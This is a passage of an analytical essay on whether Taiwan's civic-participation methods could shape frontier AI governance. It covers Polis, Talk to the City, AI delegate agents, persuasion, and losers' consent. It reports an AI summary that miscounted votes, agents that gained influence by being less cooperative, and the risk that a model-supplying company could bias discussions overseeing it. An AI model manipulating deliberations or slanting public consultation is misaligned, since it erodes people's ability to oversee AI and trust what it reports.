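Taiwan's obvious source of leverage is TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, so every frontier developer depends on Taiwan to some degree. But TSMC is a company that sells mainly to chip designers, and a threat to cut off supplies would be hard to believe because doing so would badly damage Taiwan's own economy and its relations with the United States, the country it most relies on for weapons. The government might instead use Taiwan's importance in chipmaking to ask for something modest, such as a place in joint testing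 with the American and British institutes. Even then, the state and TSMC would hold the leverage, and civic groups would benefit only if the government shared what it learned.

### Tang's condition

Audrey Tang argues that civic participation works best when an issue is urgent or when nobody knows which authority is responsible for it, as with Uber, and that it adds little otherwise. Frontier AI seems to meet both conditions, because models have already broken into real systems and no single Taiwanese ministry is responsible for general-purpose models.

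The record only partly supports Tang's condition. Taiwan's tax software was plainly the finance ministry's job, and the complaint was about an everyday irritation, yet the collaborative meetings on it were among the most productive. Responsibility for the AI Basic Act, by contrast, moved twice, which should have made the Act an ideal case for the method, but the government did not use it. Tang's condition describes when officials may welcome outside ideas, but meeting it does not ensure that they ask for them.

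Urgency can also work against participation. During the pandemic, the command centre set the targets and volunteers helped to meet them. If a dangerous AI model appeared, a popular government would probably also set the targets itself.

The condition omits that in all the successful cases, someone in Taiwan had the power to put the result into effect, whether by fining drivers, replacing the tax software or changing a regulation. Nobody in Taiwan has that power over the training or release of a frontier model.

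### What language models add

Tang and others expect language models to remove an old limit on participation. Polis handles large numbers of votes easily, but people still have to read the statements, remove duplicates and work out what the groups have in common. The Recursive Public tried a tool from the AI Objectives Institute called Talk to the City, which works in four steps:

1. A language model extracts the main arguments from what people wrote.
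2. The software turns each argument into a list of numbers, so that arguments with similar meanings have similar numbers.
3. It groups the arguments that lie close together.
4. A language model writes a label and a summary for each group.

Polis groups people by how they vote, while Talk to the City groups ideas by what they mean. Grouping by meaning can show that people who disagree about most things share a concern, and it can produce many more groups. In the pilot, though, Talk to the City suggested nearly the same label for two different groups, one about the harm AI does to the environment and the other about using AI to protect nature, so analysts had to rename them.

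The pilot's other experiment with AI raises a more serious concern. The team gave the youth discussion to Claude, which sorted 54 statements into three themes and reported a total of 925 votes for and against them. Four statements that it quoted account for 919 of those votes, which leaves six for the other 50, although each of those had received at least ten votes, counting passes. Unless almost everyone passed on those 50, the theme totals are wrong. Devine and colleagues printed them and reported that the AI summaries aligned strongly with the human ones. Models have improved enormously since 2023, and Tang now considers errors in this kind of summary negligible. The episode still shows that people responsible for checking a tidy summary can miss its errors.

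If the summaries are reliable, thousands of people could say what they want from AI and what they fear, an assembly could turn their answers into goals, and experts could write and enforce the tests. Citizens do not need to understand how a model works internally to say that it must not help anyone make a biological weapon. The weak point is the step from goals to rules. In the fraud case, Tang's later account of what the assembly had decided differed from the ministry's records, so participants should be able to see the final rules and object.

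### Sending an agent to deliberate

Anthis and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, test a more radical idea in which an AI agent interviews each person and then argues on that person's behalf. This could let people take part in far more discussions. It might even help overcome the secrecy of frontier AI, because an agent could discuss private information that a company will not release.

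In their main study, 746 people each helped divide an AI safety budget using three methods: joining the discussion themselves, sending an agent, and giving their views to a single AI model that decided alone. Most people preferred to take part themselves, but sending an agent closed 68 per cent of the gap in satisfaction between the single model and direct discussion, and 82 per cent of the gap in perceived fairness. The "direct" discussion had one human and four AI agents, so the study does not show how agents compare with a discussion among humans only.

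In another experiment, the researchers tested what gives an agent influence. Across 5,947 simulated discussions, they compared the budget each simulated person wanted with the one the group adopted. They scored each match as 100 minus half the sum of the differences. If someone wants to split the money 40, 30, 20 and 10 and the group gives every priority 25, the differences are 15, 5, 5 and 15, so the score is 80.

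Agents won budgets closer to their person's wishes when they were told to write at length, to be less cooperative or to state their preferences in numbers. Exaggerated numbers helped less than honest ones. Agents also did better when they spoke later or ran on Claude. People who know how to instruct an agent or have a better model would therefore get more of what they want. Direct discussion has always favoured confident speakers, but a company that supplied everyone's agents could bias every discussion at once, and in the oversight of AI it might be the company being overseen.

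Tang has argued against this approach. In *Conversation Networks*, Roy, Lessig and Tang (2025) imagine an "Avatar State" in which AI represents every citizen, and they worry that power would pass to whoever controls the AI. They would let AI organise data and point out patterns, but not judge what people feel or want. They propose recording group conversations, using AI to transcribe and sort them, and letting other groups hear excerpts.

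### Flooding and persuasion

The same technology makes participation easier to attack. Polis scores each statement by multiplying the groups' levels of agreement with it, which protects minorities, but fake accounts could pose as a minority. Suppose 500 real people form two equal groups, and in each group 90 per cent support statement A and 30 per cent support statement B. A scores about 0.80 and B about 0.09. Then 100 fake accounts join, reject A and support B. If the software puts them in their own group, A falls below 0.01 while B stays at about 0.09, so a sixth of the accounts would have made an unpopular statement look like the better compromise.

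Checking identities would stop the crudest attacks. Join asks for a mobile number, and the 2024 assembly invited people through random text messages, a method that is harder to flood than an open website. Neither measure helps if real participants get their arguments from a persuasive chatbot. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Members of an assembly on how to regulate AI developers might well consult those developers' chatbots. Organisers could limit the danger with balanced written material and human experts, as the 2024 assembly did, but they cannot control what people ask a chatbot at home.

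### Accepting a decision one dislikes

Any real decision about frontier AI will disappoint some people, but they are more likely to accept it if they think the process was fair. Political scientists call this acceptance losers' consent. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Ravi et al., 2026) tested whether AI could strengthen it among 181 paid participants in the United States. The topics were a minimum wage of $30 an hour, the use of race and gender in hiring, and preference for domestic workers.

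About half the participants first talked to an AI interviewer for 45 minutes about their lives and opinions. Separately, about half saw a map of other people's likely positions and could listen to clips of those people explaining their experiences. Everyone voted and then saw a decision that went against them.

Seeing the map raised people's trust in the decision by 0.71 standard deviations, a large effect, and their understanding of how it was made by 0.77. Their willingness to abide by the decision rose by only 0.34, and the evidence for that was weaker. The map did not measurably change what people thought of the policies. Those who had given an interview felt more heard, but the map raised their trust by only about 0.18. Fulay and colleagues suggest that these people had invested more in the process and so resented losing more. If so, the people who put the most work into a consultation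 may find it hardest to accept the result.

The decisions were simulated, and the researchers had picked the profiles on each map so that the crowd seemed to oppose the participant. This was a reasonable way to study how people react to losing, but the tool raised their trust in a result that no public had reached. A government or company could use such a tool to make an invented majority convincing. Anyone who uses one for a real decision would have to let outsiders recount the votes, which civic hackers could do well.

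### Advanced AI and the corridor

*AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) applies Acemoglu and Robinson's corridor to artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that performs as well as skilled professionals across a wide range of intellectual tasks. The paper describes two ways out of the corridor. AGI could create a despotic leviathan by letting a government watch and predict its citizens so closely that society can no longer resist. It could also create an absent leviathan by making companies and other private groups so capable that the state loses its authority.

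They expect the change to come through three channels. Agencies could hand individual decisions to AI, whole bureaucracies could reorganise around automated systems, and AI could change how citizens tell governments what they want. Their remedies include technology that protects privacy, institutions in which people keep meaningful oversight, and new forms of citizen participation. Taiwan has tried versions of all three remedies, including the digital wallet and the participation officers, so it is a natural place to look for lessons.

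Taiwan's experience also shows a problem with the remedies. If ministries and civic groups both rely on the same few foreign models, each may become more capable but also more dependent on companies that neither controls. Citizens might be able to analyse a budget in minutes, and officials to answer every petition in a day, but they could lose these abilities if a developer changed the model or another government cut off access. In June 2026, a decision in Washington cut off users in Taiwan from Anthropic's best models for nearly three weeks. Models that Taiwan can run on its own computers would reduce this risk, though they might not perform as well.

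Taiwanese society has relied on people inside government who would help outsiders or refuse to go along. Civil servants quietly joined g0v's projects, and city governments pulled out of the identity card trial. The first of the three channels threatens this, because an automated agency would have fewer such people.
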